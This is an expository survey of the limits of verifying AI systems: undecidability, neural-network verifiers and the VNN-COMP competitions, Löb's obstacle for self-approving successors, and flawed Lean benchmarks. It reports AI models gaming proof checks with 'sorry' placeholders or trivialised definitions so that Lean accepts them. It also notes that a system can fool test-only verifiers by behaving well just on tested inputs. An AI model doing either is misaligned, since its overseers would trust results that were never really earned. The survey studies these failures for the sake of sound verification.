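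For self-modification, he considers a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. If the rule can turn some safe program into an unsafe one, then under mild conditions no program can decide, for all programs, whether the next update will preserve their safety status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample shows that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input. If the current version answers input 0 with an even number, the update rule adds 2 to all its answers. Otherwise, the next version never answers anything. This rule makes the safe program that always answers 1 unsafe, so it meets the conditions of his theorem. But if the first version always answers 0, later versions always answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. Their behaviour never stops changing, yet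 a short proof by induction shows that they are all safe.

He also proves that a system can fool any verifier that checks only its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, by behaving well on exactly those inputs. This is a sound objection to relying on tests. He applies it to all verifiers because none can inspect infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can also read the system's code and check a proof about it.

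The paper also mishandles first-order logic. It states that first-order logic "does not contain PA" (Peano arithmetic), but PA is itself a first-order theory. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's appeal to Gödel's theorem, which applies to PA directly.

Undecidability can still matter for a single AI system, such as an agent that runs any code its users supply. The agent is one program, but its possible inputs include every other program, so no filter can accept all the harmless requests and refuse all the harmful ones. A filter can block every harmful request by refusing anything it can't show to be harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless requests too.

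### Programs designed for proof

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their own systems so that a proof of safety is possible. Kang and Kim similarly recommend that developers build a system containing an AI agent so that its safety is proved before they deploy it.

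Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose a program has a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the program deletes a file only if the counter is odd. The invariant is "the counter is even". It is true at the start, adding 2 preserves it, and it rules out the deletion. These three checks are enough even if the program runs forever. Harm that a program causes indirectly is much harder to rule out this way, because the proof then needs a model of the world outside the program.

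Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose restricting AI systems to architectures that must halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a program could in principle test it on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. An agent that calls a language model repeatedly until the model signals that it is done might never halt, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent to stop.

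Melo and colleagues published this proposal in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. The title overstates the result, because halting alone does not make such questions decidable. For example, a program can take any even number greater than 2 and print "yes" if it is the sum of two primes and "no" otherwise. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever prints "no" would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The question about the neural network is decidable because the network always halts and its input also has a fixed length. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking every input would still take far too long.

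Their more practical suggestion is to run a judge program on each output and replace any output it rejects with a safe default. Every output then passes the judge, whatever the model does. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they see defining the judge as the main difficulty.

### Almost all programs, in one machine model

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove a result that suggests the hard cases are rare for Turing machines whose tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. A fast program can decide halting for a set of these machines whose share of all n-state machines approaches 100% as n grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) uses the term "almost decidable" for sets with this feature.

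A randomly chosen machine with many states will usually enter a new state at each of its early steps, so it moves left or right at random. With probability 1, a machine moving this way eventually steps off the left end of the tape, and the computation breaks off. Almost all machines therefore fail before they do anything interesting, and a short simulation is enough to detect the failure.

The proof doesn't work for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because the machine's head has no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that a fast program can settle some fixed share of cases there. About 13.5% of large machines contain no instruction to halt, so they clearly run forever. They also warn against reading much into "almost all". If we counted every text as a C++ program, almost all programs would be trivial because they contain syntax errors. The programs people write and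 use are not a random sample, so the theorem gives no information about them.

### Finite does not mean feasible

A real computer has limited memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Kang and Kim note that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, and that checking all of them would count as a proof. But one gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and no computer could ever check 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> states. Neural networks raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each has 256 possible values, there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> different images.

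Verifiers for neural networks therefore try to cover many inputs at once. Many networks are built from units that compute a weighted sum and then apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose we want to show that the output stays below some limit for all inputs in a given range. If we knew whether each sum was positive or negative, the rest of the problem would be linear, and standard methods could solve it quickly. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of positive and negative sums.

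In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that finding a violation in such a network is NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed violation quickly, but a fast method that always finds one if it exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Let x, y and z be inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If each is exactly 0 or 1, the expression

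1 − ReLU(1 − (x + (1 − y) + z))

is 1 when "x or not y or z" is true and 0 when it is false. Another expression, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Now build a network that adds up one expression of the first kind for each of k conditions and one of the second kind for each of m variables. Its output can reach k + m/2 exactly if some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. Finding such a choice is a classic NP-complete problem.

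*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes, partly from a similar hardness claim, that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". NP-completeness is too weak to support this because it concerns the hardest cases, and networks trained for a purpose may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions in the same paper as their hardness result.

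Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can contain an encoder, which processes a whole input text, a decoder, which writes a new text one token at a time while reading back what it has written, or both. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study encoders, for which a basic question is whether any input leads to a given kind of output. They leave decoders aside because models with both parts are so expressive that almost all such questions about them are undecidable. Any proof that a question is hard for encoders also applies to these larger models, since they include encoders as a special case. A deployed model is a finite system, because its text length and the precision of its numbers are limited, but it again has too many cases to check.

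### What current verifiers attempt

Researchers compare their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The next year's competition had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The following examples from 2026 illustrate the range. A parameter is a number that training adjusts.

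| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The drone remains stable |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Small changes to the input have limited effects |
| Image classification with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
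| Generating images of a vehicle at a chosen distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The distance estimated from the image is close to the chosen one |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | Small pixel changes don't change the label |

The organisers set these problems, and verifiers didn't necessarily solve them all. Parameter counts can also mislead, since a large network with five inputs may be easier to verify than a small one with thousands. The largest language models have many billions of parameters. The two image transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each selected image, the verifier has to show that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. None of the properties in the table resembles "never gives dangerous medical advice",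 which nobody knows how to write as a formula about a network's inputs and outputs.

Most leading verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain the output. If the range stays within the permitted limits, the property is proved. But the range can be wider than it needs to be. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. When the range exceeds the limits, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. The method works on some larger networks. The team that proposed two of the image benchmarks removed the images that its simplest range calculation could already verify, to make the task harder.

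The scoring rules reflect the asymmetry between showing that a violation exists and showing that none does. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that produces it. Under these rules, a verifier that reports "no violation" has no comparable evidence to offer. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, so its users have to trust a large amount of AI-written code when it reports that a property holds.

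### The gap between real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round the result of each operation. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds the numbers in the first order would therefore exceed 0.6, despite a correct proof that the exact sum does not.

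Ladner and colleagues describe how this affected the competition. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small margin, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both answers could be correct, one for the original problem and the other for the relaxed version. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against one that reported the opposite. The organisers accept that borderline cases may come out differently on another system.

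A verifier can instead account for rounding in its ranges. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it does this correctly on ordinary processors, but they don't claim the same for graphics processors, which run most large networks.

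## Whether a reasoner can establish its own reliability

People who rely on a verifier want assurance that it doesn't make mistakes. A machine that reasons in a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot provide this by proving that everything it proves is true. By the second incompleteness theorem, it cannot even prove that the system is consistent. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. His theorem makes it hard for an AI system to approve its own successor by proof. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a related argument to conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as people are. That conclusion depends heavily on how they define these terms.

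### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem, and write Prov(A) for the formula stating that the sentence A has a proof in F. The sentence "if Prov(A), then A" then states that a proof of A in F would be reliable. Löb's theorem is this:

If F proves "if Prov(A), then A", then F proves A.

It follows from the second incompleteness theorem in four steps.

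1. Suppose F proves "if Prov(A), then A". Let F′ be F with "not A" as an extra axiom.
2. F′ proves "not Prov(A)", because Prov(A) would imply A and contradict the extra axiom.
3. If F′ were inconsistent, "not A" would lead to a contradiction in F, so F would prove A. F′ can prove this connection too. Together with "not Prov(A)", it gives a proof in F′ that F′ is consistent.
4. By the second theorem, F′ is therefore inconsistent, and so F proves A.

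Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". It would then prove Goldbach's conjecture itself. A system that proved "if this system proves A, then A is true" for every sentence A would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove this implication only for sentences it already proves, where the implication adds no assurance.

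The theorem still allows F to prove, for any particular text, "if this text is a proof of A, then A". If the text is a proof of A, then F proves A. If it isn't, F can prove that by checking it. But F cannot prove, for every statement A, that A holds if any proof of A in F exists. Set theory can prove this about proofs in Peano arithmetic but, if it is consistent, not about its own proofs.

### Approving a successor

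Suppose an AI agent tidies a company's files and deletes a file only after proving in F that it is a duplicate. Before deciding whether to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule, the agent tries to prove that the new version will delete only duplicates. It can prove that the new version will delete only files that F proves are duplicates. It must then infer "this file is a duplicate" from "F proves that this file is a duplicate", even for files that don't exist yet. By Löb's theorem, a consistent F that allowed this inference for every file would prove that every file is a duplicate.

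Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. It arises even if the new version is an exact copy of the old one. They call agents "tiling" if they approve successors very similar to themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

One solution is to give the successor a weaker formal system. For example, an agent that reasons in set theory can approve a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. But that successor can approve only something weaker still, and people who want AI systems to improve themselves want each successor to be stronger. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, which they say only partly address the underlying puzzle. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some agents that act on proofs can approve similar successors if they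 can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. The paper's example is an environment described by a causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which) with a particular structure.

Developers can also avoid the problem by preventing the agent from replacing some part of itself. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would prefer to keep one level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes more powerful. In the file example, every new version might have to submit its proofs to the original checker. Nobody would then need to approve unseen proofs in advance, but any fault in the checker would be permanent.

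Existing systems that modify themselves mostly rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that do well on software benchmarks. They find that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. A test of one version's coding doesn't directly measure how good the versions it creates will be. This difficulty is separate from Löb's theorem, since these agents don't try to prove anything about their successors.

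### Trust in degrees

People rely on their future judgment without proving that it will be right, and a machine might do the same with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day as a theorem prover slowly produces results. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

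The natural replacement for "if I prove A, then A is true" is

Pr<sub>now</sub>(A, given that Pr<sub>later</sub>(A) > p) ≥ p.

If p is 90%, a reasoner that learns it will later be more than 90% confident in A should be at least 90% confident in A now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains why even this requirement is too strong. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that is true exactly when the reasoner's later probability for L is below 90%. If the reasoner learns that this probability will be above 90%, it can conclude that L is false, so its confidence in L should drop to about zero.

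Logical inductors satisfy a slightly weaker condition. The reasoner gets a signal that changes gradually over a narrow range of later probabilities near 90%, instead of learning whether its later probability will be above exactly 90%. With this signal, the inequality holds approximately, and the error disappears in the limit. The probability of L approaches 90% so closely that the reasoner can't tell whether it will be above or below.

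This is a form of self-trust, but much weaker than a proof of reliability. The guarantee describes what happens in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If the underlying theory is consistent, the probability a logical inductor assigns to finding no contradiction within any computable number of steps specified in advance approaches 100%. Its probability that the theory will never produce a contradiction stays below 100% even in the limit, because, by Gödel's theorem, the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

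### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan consider an AI system A that may either answer a question or reply "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A is trusted if people assume that it is accurate.
- A has human-level reasoning if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, A has some chance of solving it too.

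They prove that no system has all three properties. They first posted the result under the title *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), where "safe" meant accurate and "AGI" meant a system with human-level reasoning.

The main task is to decide whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, A always finishes and doesn't use randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program called Gödel_program, which does the following:

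1. Ask A whether Gödel_program halts on every input.
2. If A answers "yes", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "yes", the program would loop and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it doesn't answer "yes", and the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that the program halts, but A can't answer "yes".

The full version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes never finish. The program takes as input another program P and a text T, which it checks instead of running A. If T is the complete record of a possible run in which A answers that P halts on every input, the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise, it returns 0. The proof then needs two lemmas.

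*If A is accurate, Gödel_program halts on every input.* The record T is finite, so the program finishes checking it. It then runs P only if A has certified P, and an accurate A certifies only programs that halt.

A never certifies Gödel_program. Suppose it did, and let T be the record of that run. On the input (Gödel_program, T), Gödel_program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

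Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma for any A, but its proof assumes that A is accurate. If A wrongly approved the program, the program could call itself forever without returning an output, and there would be no contradiction. This doesn't affect the theorem, which also assumes that A is accurate.

The same method works for other questions. Suppose a program calls A to check whether the program itself will run for more than a trillion steps, and stops at once if A returns "yes". An accurate A can't return "yes" much before the trillion steps are up, although a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that this is the right answer. So the limit also applies to some finite problems that A could solve by waiting. Another program might call A to check whether the program will ever delete a file outside its own folder, delete one if A returns "never", and otherwise do nothing. If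 A always finishes and deletes nothing itself, this program is harmless, but an accurate A can't return "never".

### Systems that are only roughly right

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that sometimes make mistakes but are calibrated. They call a system A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above 0, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt".

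The new program asks A about itself again and again, until it can estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. There are three ways for A to be wrong:

- If p is above ½, the program halts at most 1% of the time.
- If p is between 0 and ½, the program halts at least 99% of the time.
- If p is exactly ½, the sampling usually never ends, and the program halts at most 10% of the time.

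A calibrated system must therefore never answer "halts", even though the program then halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always replies "don't know", which is slightly more than they prove, because their definition would still let A answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of calibration also differs from the usual one. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. That test covers many days together, while Panigrahy and Sharan apply theirs to each program separately. A program without randomness either halts or doesn't, so a system that answers "halts" half the time fails the test on that program, however good its overall record is. Their result therefore doesn't show that a system calibrated in the forecaster's sense has to abstain.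 A logical inductor, for example, can settle on probabilities near ½ for self-referring sentences.

### Giving the machine the same assumption

A system could lack human-level reasoning in this sense because of one peculiar program and still solve every problem anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases.

People fail the test too. Suppose a program displays the question "Will this program halt?" on Alice's screen. It loops forever if she types "yes" within an hour, and halts otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't type "yes", so the program will halt. Bob, who trusts her, can prove this. By the test's standard, Alice therefore doesn't reason at a human level, and neither does Bob once someone writes a similar program about him. But Alice isn't worse at logic than Bob, since she can tell him aloud that the program will halt,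 as long as she doesn't type it.

The human's proof also assumes that A is accurate, which the human may not have proved. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program halts, and a machine could prove this too. Trusting A means, by definition, assuming that it is accurate. If people trust a system by mistake, their "proof" that the program halts may have a false conclusion.

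We could give the machine this assumption too, by building a new system, A′, with the axiom that the old system, A, is accurate. A′ can then answer the question about A's program. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that someone can write a new program about A′, and that A′ will fail on that one. This is true, but the human can handle the new program only by assuming that A′ is accurate, and so must assume one more thing than the machine at each step to stay ahead.

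A could instead assume that it is accurate, even in answers that rely on this assumption. It would then conclude that Gödel_program halts and answer "yes", but this would make the program loop forever, so using the assumption would make it false. Löb's theorem describes the corresponding problem for a formal system with an axiom stating that all its own proofs are reliable.

Sometimes a person can prove that a system is accurate. If A answers "yes" only when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic, then set theory proves that A's answers are correct. A person who accepts set theory therefore has a proof that A's program halts, but a machine that searches for proofs in set theory can find the same proof.

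The theorem shows that no accurate reasoner can correctly answer every question whose answer depends on its own reply. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call a general-purpose AI system may not be far-fetched. A developer who used an AI filter to approve software might run into this problem if some of that software consulted the filter. That would be a good reason to let the filter abstain, but not a reason to think people are generally better reasoners.

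### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose a machine working in a formal system F could prove exactly the arithmetic that you can prove. F doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G, but you can see that G is true, so you can do something that the machine cannot. The same argument works against any other machine, so you are not a machine.

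The standard objection is that you can see only that *if F is consistent*, then G is true, and F proves this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, you have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match your own reasoning, and you can't be certain that your own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan trace objections to this argument back to Turing.

The paper also distinguishes its result from Lucas's and Penrose's. It doesn't claim that people can outdo every machine, and it openly states its assumption that A is accurate. This protects the theorem from the standard objection, but it also makes the comparison between people and machines much weaker, because it isn't surprising that a person who may assume A is accurate can prove something that A can't prove without that assumption.

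Lucas's argument has another gap. Even if you were certain your reasoning was consistent, you would have to know which system F describes it before you could write down G, and you might be a machine without knowing which one.

### What a machine can know about itself

Logicians have studied this possibility by treating a machine as an idealized knower, which never believes anything false and knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox about such knowers, now called the Knower paradox. In one version, S is a sentence that is true exactly when the knower doesn't know S. We assume that whatever the knower knows is true, that the knower knows this, and that it knows how S is defined.

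1. If the knower knew S, then S would be true, and so the knower would not know S.
2. The knower therefore doesn't know S, which means that S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove S from things that the knower knows, so the knower does know S. This contradicts step 2.

To avoid the contradiction, we have to drop one of the assumptions or use a language that cannot express S. Stewart Shapiro's Epistemic Arithmetic (1985) uses such a language. It adds a symbol K, for "the knower knows that", to the language of Peano arithmetic. K goes in front of a sentence, as "not" does, rather than expressing a property of the sentence's number, so the diagonal lemma can't be applied to it directly.

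The paradox returns if the knower is a machine that knows its own code. Suppose it knows that program n lists exactly the sentences that it knows. Arithmetic can express "program n never lists this sentence", and the machine knows that this amounts to "I don't know this sentence". The three steps above then lead to a contradiction. William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that such self-knowledge is inconsistent with Epistemic Arithmetic, in which the machine also knows that it is truthful.

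Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could still know it was *some* machine, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful and that some program lists everything it knows, but it doesn't know which program. In the same way, someone can know that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one. The proof uses results about ordinals, the numbers that describe infinite orderings like the one in Gentzen's consistency proof.

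Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, makes the opposite trade. His machine knows exactly which program it is, and everything it knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true. He builds it as follows:

1. For each number n, write down a list of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, some basic rules for K, and the statement that program n lists everything the machine knows. Add that the machine knows all these axioms. Leave out the axiom that whatever the machine knows is true.
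2. Define the machine's knowledge as everything that follows from the list.
3. Find a number n for which program n really does list everything that follows from the list for n. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that use their own code, guarantees that there is one.

The statement about program n would be false for most numbers, but it is true for the number in step 3, and Alexander checks that the other axioms are true as well. The machine is therefore truthful, but if it also knew this, Reinhardt's contradiction would return. Alexander had described a similar machine in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011). In *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), he explains that Carlson's proof took so much more work because Carlson's machines know that they are truthful.

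No person or language model is a knower of this kind, because both make mistakes and miss most of the consequences of what they know. These theorems don't rule out a real system estimating its reliability from a record of its errors, as people do.

Alexander also has a result about several machines that bears on approving a successor. If the machines are in an ordering with no endless descent, they can all know one another's exact code, and each can know that the machines below it are truthful. A machine can therefore know that its successor is truthful if the successor is lower in the ordering. If the ordering descends forever, no such machines exist, provided they must also know some basic facts about ordinals that a program can describe. An endless line of successors would be an endlessly descending ordering if each machine had to know that all the later ones were truthful.

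## What a checked proof does and does not certify

When a separate checker accepts a machine's proof, people don't have to trust the machine to know that the formal statement follows from the axioms. They still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. The possible mismatch is called the specification gap. In mathematics, an expert can often close this gap by carefully reading a few lines of Lean. For a claim about a virus or a spacecraft, there may be no adequate formal statement to read.

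### From a problem to a score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow a problem through a typical test of an AI theorem prover:

1. Someone poses the problem in ordinary language.
2. A person or a model translates it into a Lean statement.
3. A model writes a proof of that statement.
4. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
5. The testers count the accepted proofs and report a score.

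The kernel's guarantee covers only step 4. If it accepts the proof, the Lean statement is a theorem. The problem may still be wrong, the translation may have changed its meaning, and the testers may have counted something the kernel never accepted.

One problem in the benchmark ProverBench went wrong at step 1. It gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)<sup>n</sup>, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so the left side of the original equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The formula should have x and u swapped, which gives x = 1 and y = 4 and makes both sides 16. The translation into Lean added a second error because it omits the condition u = y − 2x, so u can be any whole number.

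### Two mistranslations

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The difference between two natural numbers must also be a natural number, so Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0. Suppose we want to state that if n − 5 = 0, then n = 5. If the translator declares n as a natural number, the statement is false, because 3 − 5 also equals 0. The prover is then not at fault for failing to prove it.

The same choice can make a false claim provable. The claim "n − 5 is never negative" is false in ordinary arithmetic when n = 3, but it is a theorem about Lean's natural numbers. Declaring n as an integer gives both claims their usual meaning.

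A mistranslation can also produce a condition that nothing satisfies. CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, once included a problem about the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But a shift of 0 places leaves every sequence unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and no positive N can meet the condition. Any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so a prover could have "solved" the problem regardless of what it asked to be proved. The translator should have required that no positive number below N be a period.

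People who compare a Lean statement with the original can make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a vector space exercise as an example of a missing hypothesis, because the Lean version omits the textbook's assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. They call this assumption essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions if we accept the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore true, though more general than the exercise.

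Translation can also expose faults in the original. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* examines a lemma from a 1999 textbook by Ljung on recovering random noise from the signal it produces. The textbook proof changes the order of summation in an infinite double sum without justifying the change. Lean required a justification, and it turned out that the step can fail. The lemma's wording may suggest that it holds for every possible sequence of noise, but it holds only with probability 1.

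### The audit of Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for hazards such as natural-number subtraction and division by a value that might be zero. They ran the programs on 13 variants of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the audit produced a machine-checkable certificate, such as specific numbers for which the supposed theorem is false.

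These figures are not error rates. The 13 variants include copies and revisions of the same problems, and one statement can set off several warnings. Most findings are only warnings. For example, when a statement divides by x, the program tries to prove that x is not zero and reports a finding if it fails. The statement may still be correct, because it may rule out zero in a form that the program doesn't recognise. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed enough of them to cut the findings by about 35%, and it dismissed none that the auditors had confirmed as real.

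The certified faults are also spread unevenly. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, and nearly all of those seem to come from using axioms in place of statements to prove. Across seven versions of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the number of certified faults ranges from 0 to 13. Researchers often publish miniF2F scores without specifying which version they used.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two provers on 20 problems with certified faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the auditors corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2, so the faults had made both look slightly worse than they were. ProofNet, a set of university-level exercises, had the opposite fault. Some of its statements were weaker than the original exercises, and provers scored lower on a version that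 people had corrected. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the individual problems are sound.

### Proofs that miss the point

Rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof does not necessarily encourage it to prove what its developers intended. The crudest shortcut is the command "sorry", which tells Lean to assume a result without proof. This is easy to detect, because Lean normally gives a warning, and "sorry" appears in the list of axioms that the theorem depends on.

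Benchmark designers use the same command to mark where a proof should go. The command also adds the unproved statement to the facts that later code can cite, so a model can "prove" the statement by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a command that displays the statement without making it available as a fact.

A shortcut in a definition is harder to detect. Suppose a model has to prove that there are infinitely many primes and can write its own definitions. If it defines a prime as any number greater than 1, the proof takes one line. Every step is valid and the list of axioms looks normal. Only someone who reads the definition will see that the theorem is not about primes.

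*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites counts of both kinds from other work published in 2026. In one swarm (a large group of AI agents working together), 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In the other case, Lean compiled 44 proofs from a single combination of model and benchmark, and auditors rejected 19 of them because they relied on a placeholder such as "sorry". Acceptance by Lean can therefore be a very poor measure of success in a particular project, but these counts don't show how common such shortcuts are overall.

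Some proofs mislead because the formal statement is flawed, not because the model took a shortcut. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, proved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. In a formalization of results about gases, described in the review of agent swarms, a human reviewer noticed that a statement about a class of functions was trivially true because the class contained only the function that is always zero.

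### OpenAI's proofs of 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company says an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. The public files list no uses of "sorry" in the main formalized results, which correspond to all ten announced results.

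*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that readers might assume are verified: the statement in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. The kernel checks only the first. Someone has to compare the Lean statement with the manuscript, and judging the achievement also requires knowledge of earlier work. For example, reviewers found the proofs in one chapter convincing but thought OpenAI should claim less originality, because the general methods were already established.

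The audit covers 18 assessments of individual chapters, as they stood on 27 August. None of them identifies an error in a main result that has held up under further checking. Sienicki and Sienicki wrote some of this material, so their article is not an outside review of it. They do not treat the absence of known errors as full verification. For example, one reviewer of the first chapter recalculated an important constant but didn't rederive all the estimates. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each.

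One reported error was the auditors' own mistake. In an early audit of the sixth chapter, on a problem in quantum information, they objected that a condition used the probability of success where it should have used the probability of failure. The manuscript correctly used the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after they looked at the original page.

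Reviewers disagreed more seriously about the eighth chapter, which proves an inequality about volumes. One recommended minor revisions. Another found several steps too compressed to check and recommended major revisions, but did not identify a false step. The Lean proof could settle whether the theorem is true even if the written argument has gaps, as long as the Lean statement matches the theorem. But it would not give readers a written argument they can follow.

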